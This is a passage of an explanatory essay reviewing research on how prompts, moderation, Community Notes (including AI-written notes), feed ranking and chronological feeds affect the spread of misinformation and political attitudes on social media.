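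The branching model gives a rough estimate of how much a small reduction in sharing at each step could shrink a whole cascade. The earlier false rumour had a reproduction number of 0.95 and an average cascade of 20 people. A prompt that reduced sharing by 10 percent at every step, as in the survey experiments, would cut that average to about 7. A reduction of 2.6 percent, as in the hour after Facebook's advertisement, would cut it to about 13. Even the smaller effect would therefore be worth having for a rumour this infectious, provided it lasted and applied to everyone who might pass the rumour on.

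Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate the wider effect of accuracy prompts using a more realistic network. They built a model from records of Twitter users who retweeted Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. For each month, the model estimates which posts a user would see, based on what that user and similar users retweeted the previous month and on how often each politician or outlet posted. It then estimates how likely the user is to retweet each of those posts.

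Pisani and colleagues simulated accuracy prompts by reducing the average chance of retweeting an untrustworthy source by 10 percent, the figure from Pennycook and Rand's pooled experiments. When every user received the prompts, retweets fell by an average of only 0.3 per user per month. The researchers also measured segregation, or how far the audiences of different politicians and outlets divided into separate clusters. It fell in 49 percent of the simulations, about as often as expected if the prompts had no effect.

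The model may overestimate the prompts' effect because it applies that effect to a whole month, while the Facebook trial detected an effect within an hour but not over three weeks. But it may also underestimate the effect, because its users retweet politicians and news outlets but don't pass posts on to one another, so preventing one retweet can't prevent others further along a chain. The simulation measured how much users retweeted and how divided they were, not whether what they saw was true.

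A field trial could get closer to an answer by assigning prompts to whole communities instead of scattered users. If everyone in randomly chosen towns received them, most people who saw a local rumour would face the same friction, and researchers could compare its spread with that of rumours in other towns. The trial would also need to run long enough for people to get used to the prompts, and researchers would need to count both the accurate and the false posts that stopped spreading.

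## Can moderation and fact-checking slow a false story in time?

A prompt or a forwarding limit can apply from the moment a post appears, because nobody first has to decide whether the post is true. Moderators and fact-checkers do have to decide, and the post usually goes on spreading until they have. The share of the total spread that they prevent is roughly:

reduction in later spread × share of the spread still to come

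If a warning label halves resharing but appears after three-quarters of the reshares would already have happened, it prevents one in eight reshares. A label that cuts resharing by only a quarter would prevent just as many if it appeared when half the reshares were still to come.

### Who sees a false story, and who believes it

Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, estimated how quickly false news on Twitter reached the people likely to believe it. On 31 weekdays between November 2019 and February 2020, they took the most popular article from each of five groups of news sites, two mainstream and three low-quality. Six professional fact-checkers rated each article, and the researchers used the most common verdict. This gave 139 articles, 102 true and 37 false or misleading.

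To estimate exposure, the researchers collected the tweets that linked to each article in its first week and the followers of everyone who posted them. To estimate belief, they asked about 90 Americans per article, within 48 hours of publication, whether its central claim was true. They then inferred Twitter users' politics, mostly from the accounts they followed, and estimated their belief from the answers of survey respondents with similar politics. Suppose an article reached 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and 40 percent of the liberals and 10 percent of the conservatives in the survey believed it. The article would then have 50 "receptive" users.

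The false articles produced about 16.5 million potential exposures, 5.8 million of them among users likely to believe what they saw. On average, a false article reached half of this receptive audience within three hours and 61 percent within six. The receptive share of newly exposed users fell from 42.8 percent in the first hour to 37.7 percent by the 24th.

These totals are upper limits, because Tokita and colleagues assumed that every follower eventually saw the tweet, usually within a few hours. They also assumed that belief depended only on politics. The survey may have made people more careful than they would be while scrolling, and it can't show that anyone on Twitter changed their mind.

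### What a late label or demotion can still prevent

The researchers then replayed the spread of the 37 false articles, removing some of the retweets or views after a chosen delay. When they removed a retweet, they also removed the later retweets that depended on it. The table shows the results with no delay.

| Measure | Assumed effect on each user | Average cut in exposure among receptive users |
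|---|---|---|
| Extra steps before retweeting | 75% less likely to retweet | Up to 16.5% |
| Fact-check label | 25% less likely to retweet, 17% less likely to believe | Up to 22.4% |
| Light demotion | 25% less likely to see each tweet | Up to 21.7% |
| Heavy demotion | 75% less likely to see each tweet | Up to 68.2% |

Stopping three in four retweets achieved little because accounts with many followers had posted many of the articles themselves, and friction on retweeting does not affect those original tweets. Most of the label's effect comes from the assumed drop in belief, which would account for 17 percent even if nobody retweeted less.

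Heavy demotion cut exposure by 60 percent or more if it began within an hour, but by 25 percent or less if it began after ten hours.

Tokita and colleagues knew of no public study that measured the strength of demotion, so they assumed round numbers. Their method may understate the value of demotion, since it hides tweets from some users but keeps the retweets those users would have made. But they simulated only articles that fact-checkers had already judged false. A platform that acted within an hour would also demote some accurate articles by mistake, and the simulation doesn't account for that harm.

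### Demoting repeat offenders

A platform can act sooner if it judges the account instead of waiting for a verdict on each post. Facebook does this when it demotes groups that repeatedly share misinformation. Outside researchers found that engagement per post in such groups fell by 16 to 31 percent, depending on how they identified the groups. Engagement per article on Facebook fell by about 45 percent for websites with at least two articles that fact-checkers had marked false.

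Those figures are consistent with demotion, but they measure reactions, not how many people saw the posts. The groups kept posting about as much as before, with a similar proportion of low-quality links, and their total engagement didn't decline over time. Total engagement with the websites also followed a similar pattern on Twitter, where Facebook's policy doesn't apply, so a lasting effect is doubtful. Demoting a group for its past record also reduces the reach of its accurate posts.

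### How Community Notes reaches a verdict

X leaves the verdict to its users. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers called contributors rate notes about misleading posts, and those who have successfully rated enough of them can also write their own. A note is a short text, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors can see the note. They rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and software tries to explain each rating with this sum:

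predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software works out every term from the ratings alone. It gives similar viewpoint values to raters who tend to agree. On X, these values closely match raters' positions on the political left or right, according to Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

If 30 people on one side rate a note about the school's water as helpful and 30 on the other side rate it as unhelpful, the viewpoint term explains the split, so the note's own helpfulness score stays low. If both groups find the note helpful, viewpoint can't explain their agreement and the score rises. This approach, called bridging, favours content that appeals to people who usually disagree. X shows the note to everyone if it scores at least 0.40, doesn't lean too far to either side and passes some further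 checks.

Agreement of this kind takes time to collect. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the software treats each note as though it already had about nine ratings that found nothing helpful in it. For a note with k real ratings, the score is approximately:

score = average support × k / (k + 9)

"Average support" here means the average rating after the software adjusts for raters' generosity and viewpoint. To score 0.40, a note needs average support of 0.76 if it has 10 ratings, but only 0.47 if it has 50. A note with average support of 0.6 qualifies at its 18th rating.

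This rule stops a handful of friends from getting a note published, but it can also keep a good note from being published when few contributors see the post. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had met the main conditions except the minimum score. A third had enough support per rating and lacked only enough ratings. Many would never get them, because 44 percent of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day.

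X then takes about 20 minutes to include new ratings in the calculation and holds a successful note for roughly another 45 minutes before showing it. Only 9 percent of notes ever appear, on average 26 hours after the post. Of the 43,782 notes that X displayed in the data for *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30.2 percent later disappeared as more ratings came in.

Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are stronger on eight measures than those of at least five notes X has already published. When replayed on past data, this rule increased the number of notes shown by 39 percent. For notes that X also published, the rule showed them a median of 0.9 hours sooner. The rule would also be easier to abuse. Five established accounts working together could push through 17.7 percent of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0 percent under X's current rules.

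### How much a note slows a post

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted mix of posts that never got a visible note but had gained views, likes, replies and reposts at a similar rate until the note appeared.

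In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts than its comparison without a note. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6 percent, because most of the spread came before the note. Without notes, these posts would have averaged 2,234 reposts each, and about three-quarters of those had already happened when the note appeared.

| Time from post to note | Cut in reposts after the note | Cut in total reposts |
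|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

In the slowest group, posts gained more views and replies after the note than the comparison posts did, so a very late note may draw attention to a post that people had forgotten. Posts with fast and slow notes may also differ in other ways, and the table doesn't separate those differences from the effect of speed.

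Notes reduced later views by just 13.5 percent, far less than they reduced reposts. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that X and Meta don't automatically limit the reach of a post that has a note, so notes slow a post only by changing what readers decide to do. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened chains of reposts more than the overall fall in reposts would explain, which suggests that notes influence strangers further along the chain more than the author's own followers.

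Two other studies found a similar gap between the effect of notes on sharing after they appear and their effect on total sharing. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) reports that notes cut later sharing by almost half but total retweets by only 16 to 21 percent. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found that notes reduced spread by 62.0 percent after they appeared, but by 15.3 percent over a post's first 36 hours. They revised the first figure to 61.2 percent in the published version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (2026).

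Chuai and colleagues' estimate is higher than Slaughter and colleagues' partly because it covers a longer period, during which notes became more effective. For the months that both studies cover, the monthly estimates from Chuai's team ranged from 45.6 to 55.2 percent. Chuai's team also found that a displayed note roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete the post.

In their data, half of a post's reposts came within about six hours, but the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. They calculated that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1 percent. The fastest note took 74 minutes, and only about one in twenty appeared within four hours.

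### What AI-written notes changed

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. Both people and AI write notes, but only people rate them, as proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025).

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes X displays each day rose by 86.0 percent in the first year. Their AI writer produced 52 percent of displayed notes in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60 percent of the time. It also seems to reach posts that people neglect, since 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note had no human proposal.

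However, AI writers start late because they choose from lists of posts that users have already questioned. Half of the posts on the broadest list were more than three hours old. Li and Bakker encountered this delay when they operated their own AI writer for three months. Raters across the political spectrum scored its notes higher on average than human notes on the same posts, yet X displayed 13.07 percent of the AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human ones. The human note usually came first and had more time to collect ratings. The median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes.

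Writing notes faster doesn't bring in more people to rate them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, submitted notes rose 59 percent while ratings per note fell 35 percent. Together, these figures imply that total ratings rose only about 3 percent. Miller and colleagues try to save raters' time by having their software delete its own notes when early ratings are poor. Even so, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, and more than half of the notes still waiting have fewer than that.

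X has also tried having AI draft a note and revise it in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that these notes improved with revision, but only 1.8 percent reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 percent of notes by people. The collaborative notes also took longer to get a verdict. Half had five raters or fewer, and most people who rated the first version never rated the second.

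AI also produces some of the material that needs checking. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that a first note took 11.3 hours to appear on posts with AI-generated video, compared with 9.1 hours for other misleading videos, though raters then agreed more often. The studies of how notes affect reposts all use data from before AI began writing notes, so it isn't yet clear how much more of a false post's spread notes now prevent.

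### Pausing posts that spread fast

If reviewers can't judge a post sooner, a platform could slow its spread until they do. Some researchers and campaigners have proposed a "circuit breaker", named after the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too quickly. When a post gains views or reshares faster than a set limit, software would stop recommending it or block resharing until a reviewer had looked at it. The reviewer would then release the post, label it or keep it restricted.

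The trigger is speed, so the platform doesn't need to judge whether the post is true. But speed is a poor sign that a post is false. In Tokita and colleagues' sample, the average true article had about 4.8 million potential exposures and the average false one about 450,000. A limit low enough to catch the false articles would have stopped most of the true ones too, many of them from large news organisations. A platform could exempt those organisations, but it would be favouring established publishers over a parent with a genuine laboratory report about the school's water.

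A pause would also come too late for a post from an account with millions of followers, many of whom would see it before its reshares reached any limit. Reviewers would need to work quickly. If X paused posts until a typical community note appeared, the pause would last most of a day. People could abuse the system by resharing an accurate post in a coordinated burst to get it paused.

After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook introduced emergency "break glass" measures, some of which reduced political content in feeds and made it harder to join political groups or share political posts, as Garland and colleagues recount. Platforms can apply such measures without judging individual posts, but the measures also slow accurate political news.

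In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues modeled the spread of false stories somewhat like that of infections. They fitted the model to 10.5 million tweets about false claims in the 2020 US election, then used it to test measures such as removing posts, slowing viral ones, prompting users and banning repeat offenders. In the model, single measures did little at realistic strengths, but several modest ones together reduced misinformation substantially.

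The branching model used earlier gives one reason to combine measures. Take a rumour with a reproduction number of 1.3 and three measures that each cut it by 10 percent. One measure lowers it to 1.17 and two lower it to 1.05, so the rumour keeps growing. The third lowers it to 0.95, and the rumour dies out. This assumes the measures don't overlap. If the people who heed a prompt are the same ones who would have heeded a label, adding the label slows the rumour much less.

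### Checking before publication

Community Notes checks a correction before the public sees it, but the post it corrects appears immediately. Some subreddits instead hold new posts until a moderator approves them, much as Slashdot's editors choose which stories to run. A false post that a moderator catches this way reaches nobody. When moderators act after publication, people can always see the post for some time first. Even on Slashdot, readers typically took about half an hour to push a poor comment out of view.

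The work is manageable only when few people post. If checking a submission takes three minutes, a subreddit with 200 submissions a day needs ten hours of volunteers' time daily. On X, the broadest list of posts that users had questioned grew by about 24,000 a day in June 2026. Checking those at ten minutes each would take about 500 people working eight-hour days, and the posts together accounted for only 8.1 percent of views on the platform. To check every post before publication, X would have to rely almost entirely on software.

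In three or even ten minutes, a moderator can check whether a headline matches the article, but not whether the water contains lead. Tokita and colleagues gave each of 155 articles to six professional fact-checkers and had to discard 16 because they couldn't agree. A moderator who can't tell whether a story is true risks rejecting a true story or publishing a false one.

Holding posts for approval also delays accurate ones. If the queue is six hours long, a warning about lead in the water reaches parents six hours later, perhaps after their children have drunk it at lunch. A subreddit about history loses little by waiting until the evening, so advance approval suits it far better than a neighbourhood forum where people post urgent warnings. Queues can also grow quickly. If moderators can approve 20 posts an hour and 30 arrive, the wait lengthens by half an hour every hour. It is likely to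 be longest during breaking news, when both rumours and warnings are most common.

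## Does ranking by engagement lower the quality of what people see?

Moderators and fact-checkers judge posts one at a time, while ranking software decides the place of every post in the feed. If the software consistently favours worse material, it can do more harm than moderators and fact-checkers can undo. Researchers test this by comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, or with what users say they would like to see. They have measured tone more often than accuracy, but a post's tone does not establish whether it is true. An angry post about lead in a school's water, for example, may be correct.

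### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed while hiding the page from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions the author expressed and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it attacked the other side.

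| Participants' rating | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings of chronological tweets varied. If ratings followed a bell curve, 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the feeds were equally angry. For partisanship, 0.24 would mean about 57 percent. The software therefore made feeds noticeably angrier and somewhat more partisan, but the ratings of the two feeds still overlapped a lot.

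Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but liked its political tweets less, so the software probably chose better on other subjects. Choosing to follow angry accounts can't explain the extra anger, because participants had also chosen the accounts in the chronological feed. Participants might have misjudged authors' emotions, but an AI model, GPT-4, gave similar results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the audit describes the feed in 2023.

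Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. These feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked ones. But nearly all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer insults aimed at Democrats but about as many aimed at Republicans.

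A small change avoided most of this problem. When several tweets had the same score, the researchers chose those without hostility rather than picking at random, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's software had picked half of them. A platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side.

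An experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build custom feeds, supports the finding on tone. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* reports that they analysed about 20 million posts and found that the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content. The researchers built this feed to imitate those on X and Meta's platforms, so the result shows what ranking by engagement tends to do rather than the exact effect of any company's software.

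Another of the three feeds applied a hidden friction to accounts that engagement ranking usually promotes too much, making them less prominent regardless of what they posted. Northwestern University (2026) reports that this feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

### Posts that clash with users' values

Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead surveyed 715 American users of X, recruited in September and October 2024, about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A browser extension recorded each person's For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and an AI model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post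 from a followed account more likely to appear in For You.

People's own values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but of −0.15 with the values that the ranking favoured. A negative rank correlation means that two lists tend to run in opposite orders. So people had chosen accounts that suited their values, but the ranking slightly favoured the posts that suited them least. It favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules over posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature.

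| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the mismatch. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of participants' engagement, but X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with a post about strict border enforcement, the software may count the reply as interest and show more such posts, which lead to more arguments. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, so Stanford HAI goes too far when it summarises the study as finding that people engage more with content they disagree with.

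The evidence on replies is thin, because only about 65 (6.8 percent) of the 961 actions in the analysis of participants' own behaviour, which covered 149 people, were replies. The study also didn't test whether replying causes the feed to change. The evidence for a gap between the parties is stronger, since the gap appeared again in a second study, where the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. However, the researchers seem to have compared everyone with the same average figures for what the ranking favours. If so, the gap shows that X's ranking fits Republicans' values better, not that it treats individual Democrats differently.

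X didn't respond formally, but Bier, its former head of product, replied to the study in a post: "This is no longer true". Bier said that a boost for replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. The boost dates from July 2026, almost two years after the researchers collected their data, so the study can't show whether it worked, and Bier gave no figures that others could check. But Bier also said X had known that angry replies led people to see more of the same, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). That supports the explanation that Epstein and colleagues couldn't test.

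Information is no worse for clashing with a reader's values. An accurate report on crime may offend a reader who cares most about compassion, and a feed that never offended its users would leave out a lot of true news. The study is therefore better evidence of whether the feed serves its users than of whether it misinforms them.

### Reliable and unreliable news

The evidence on news sources is less consistent. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia. Quality probably falls if activists' posts replace reporting, but activists also share accurate reports, and counting posts by type of account doesn't measure how many were false.

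In a 2020 experiment on Facebook by Andrew Guess and colleagues, people who switched to a chronological feed saw more from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the ranked feed. A chronological feed shows every post from a followed page, even if the page posts rumours ten times a day. Meta's ranked feed also demotes problematic posts, so it combines engagement ranking with friction, and the friction alone could explain the result.

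Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the timing of the experiment exaggerated the algorithm's advantage. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking as an emergency measure to slow false claims of voter fraud, which reduced misinformation in the ranked feed that the control group was using. For part of its run, the experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. It still shows that ranking can reduce exposure to unreliable sources when a company wants it to, but not that Facebook's ranking usually does.

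X's software may also limit the reach of some unreliable material, since lower-quality links on X gained much less in views than in likes and reshares in the seven-platform comparison discussed earlier.

There is good evidence that engagement ranking makes feeds angrier and more partisan, but only mixed evidence that it makes the news in them less reliable. The difference may come from what companies choose to demote. They can demote a page that fact-checkers have repeatedly found to publish false claims, but a post doesn't break the rules just by being angry, and angry posts attract replies.

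### How a few eager readers change the ranking

Audits record what a feed contains at one moment. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied how a ranking develops as people use it. In their model, readers with political positions from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right) arrive one at a time and see ten articles about the same event, two from outlets at each position. Each reader clicks on one article and may then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. The click adds this many points to the article's popularity:

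points = (1 + η × highlighted) × (1 − λ × other group)

"Highlighted" is 1 if the reader highlights the article and 0 if not. The model has separate rankings for the left, the centre and the right, and "other group" is 1 in the rankings of the two groups the reader doesn't belong to. η is the extra reward for active engagement, and λ is the degree of personalisation. When λ is 0, everyone sees the same list, as on an aggregator. When λ is 1, each group's list depends only on that group's behaviour.

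Suppose 20 people click a centrist article and 6 of them highlight it, while 14 people click an extreme one and 7 of them highlight it. If the ranking counts only clicks, the centrist article leads 20 points to 14. If each highlight adds 100 points (η = 100), the extreme article leads 714 to 620.

To see how real people behave, the researchers showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of articles on immigration, vaccination, climate change and gender policies in May and June 2025. Readers preferred articles from their own side. Moving an article up one place made a click 9 percent more likely, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the tenth. After clicking, nearly half of the readers with extreme views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 percent of moderates and centrists. Readers with extreme views therefore have more influence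 wherever the software promotes articles that get likes and shares.

In a second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to clicks and highlights. Some saw a shared list ranked only by clicks, and others saw fully personalised lists with η at 100. On the shared list, centrist articles ranked highest, at 2.4 on average, while extreme-right articles averaged 7.7. On the personalised lists of right-leaning readers, centrist articles averaged 5.5 and extreme-right articles 3.2. Among both left- and right-leaning readers, clicks on extreme articles from their own side rose by about 20 percent, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. Centrist readers' clicks hardly changed.

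The experiment changed personalisation and the engagement reward together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In simulations, both pushed readers towards more extreme articles, but personalisation did more to separate left from right. A shared page that rewarded highlights separated the two sides less than personalised lists without that reward. This partly supports the common front page of an aggregator, though votes there are a kind of active engagement, so eager readers would still have extra influence.

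A reward of 100 is also very large. The researchers ran only three separate lists for each topic and condition, which is too few to establish the difference if each list counts as one result. They classified articles by the politics of the outlet, not by accuracy, so a rise in extreme articles isn't necessarily a rise in false ones. Participants had to choose one article about an assigned event, and only said whether they would share it. On a real platform, people with moderate views might ignore politics, which would give the most committed readers even more influence.

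### What ranking teaches people to post

All of these comparisons treat the available posts as fixed, but Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that engagement ranking is a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, people who want an audience learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone, including those who never open a ranked feed.

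If Clementson is right, audits and experiments on scattered users underestimate the effect of ranking. Suppose 10 percent of posts would be angry if no platform ranked by engagement, but 15 percent are now because people have learned to post more anger. If 20 percent of the posts in a ranked feed are angry, an audit comparing it with a chronological feed will measure a difference of 5 percentage points, half of the true effect. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that ranking also influences whom people follow, so even a chronological feed partly reflects earlier ranking.

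Psychological research supports the claim that people learn from rewards. In *From Likes to Trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) report that users quickly learn that interesting, attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. They propose rewarding accuracy, for example by letting readers mark posts they trust, and say their research shows this can reduce misinformation while maintaining engagement. The team of the Fox News producer quoted earlier learned in the same way, posting divisive material because it drew comments.

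But people also learn what to post from the likes they get on chronological feeds. On Mastodon, which has no engagement ranking, lower-quality links also drew more engagement. Ranking should strengthen this effect, because it shows posts that get strong reactions to more people, which brings more reactions. None of this evidence shows how much of today's misinformation exists because of ranking, and neither does Clementson's article, which is a commentary.

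A platform-wide change would be a better test. If angry replies really became less valuable on X in July 2026, accounts that depended on them should have gradually changed what they posted. Researchers could compare those accounts' posts before and after the change, and with their posts on another platform whose rules stayed the same. The US election campaign in the autumn would complicate the comparison, since politicians and activists had other reasons to post more angrily.

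### Does engagement show what people want?

Companies can reply that nobody forces people to read, watch or argue. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do (their revealed preferences) more than what they say (their stated preferences), because people give survey answers that make them look good. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

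People also look for extreme material themselves. Media Bias Detector's *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation* cites research by Hosseinmardi and Watts finding that user demand is the main reason people consume extreme content. It also cites a later study in which only 0.4 percent of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. These findings are a serious objection to the idea that software drives unwilling people to extremes, but a weaker defence of engagement ranking in general, because a feed can fill up with needless anger without recommending extremist content.

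Different kinds of engagement can also reveal different preferences. In the study of X, what people reposted matched their values much better than what they replied to. A company that relies only on behaviour must still decide how much each action counts. If it gives replies a high weight, it assumes that people who argue with a post want to see more like it.

People may later regret reading posts they freely chose. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with others based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that counts only clicks would choose the first kind and might lose customers without knowing why.

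Asking people what they want produces a very different feed from ranking by engagement. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set sliders for 19 values and reordered their feeds to match. For two posts picked at random, the new order and the engagement ranking put the same one first only about 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. Some of this difference is not evidence against engagement ranking, since the sliders don't account for a post's topic, such as football or cooking.

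Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers of shared values, but he also compared thinking about one's values before opening a feed to pumping the brakes. This friction comes before scrolling, and people need not repeat it for every post. Reflecting on values doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone may sincerely want rumours that flatter their own side. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that tend to draw more engagement from those they thought an ideal feed should put first. They also weighed trustworthiness against relevance, so reliability wasn't all they wanted from a feed.

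Companies that sell advertising might still resist any ranking that reduces the time people spend. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how changes to ranking affected that time among 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension left some people's feeds alone and changed others in one of five ways, such as adding posts from credible news organisations or favouring posts that bridge political divides. On average, the five changes lowered active time slightly on Facebook and Reddit, by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, and raised it by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Participants with changed feeds also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. People might respond differently on their phones, where the extension didn't work.

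## Does changing the feed change political attitudes?

Reading angry posts, even for years, doesn't necessarily change people's opinions of others. In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues measured the immediate effect by asking participants, after each tweet, how they felt about their own political side and the other one. Tweets from the engagement-ranked feed tended to leave people feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from the chronological feed did. But participants reported these feelings seconds after reading each tweet, and the feelings may not have lasted the day.

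To measure longer-term effects, researchers have to randomly assign people to different feeds, wait, and then survey them. They have done this in several large field experiments since 2020. Two of the main ones compared ranked and chronological feeds, and two others changed how a feed ranked posts.

### A chronological feed during the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. A random group of consenting users got a chronological feed, while a control group kept the ranked one. The experiment was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the one that removed reshares. The academics chose the questions and had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical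 reasons, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023).

The new order changed what people saw:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
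| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Participants with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the ranked feed. They spent 37 percent more time per day than the average US user, compared with 73 percent more for the ranked group.

After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Some of the changes in content were small in absolute terms. A rise of 68.8 percent from a base of 2.6 percent adds fewer than two untrustworthy posts to every hundred, and the fall in uncivil posts removes between one and two. The changes may also have offset one another, since Facebook users saw more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but also fewer insults and more posts from moderate friends. The result is good evidence that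 switching to a chronological feed made little difference overall, but it doesn't show that each of these changes would have had no effect by itself.

A narrower companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. Removing reshares hadn't changed attitudes either.

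Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why. They suggested to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics that three months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, or people get their information from many other places.

### Which ranked feed was the comparison?

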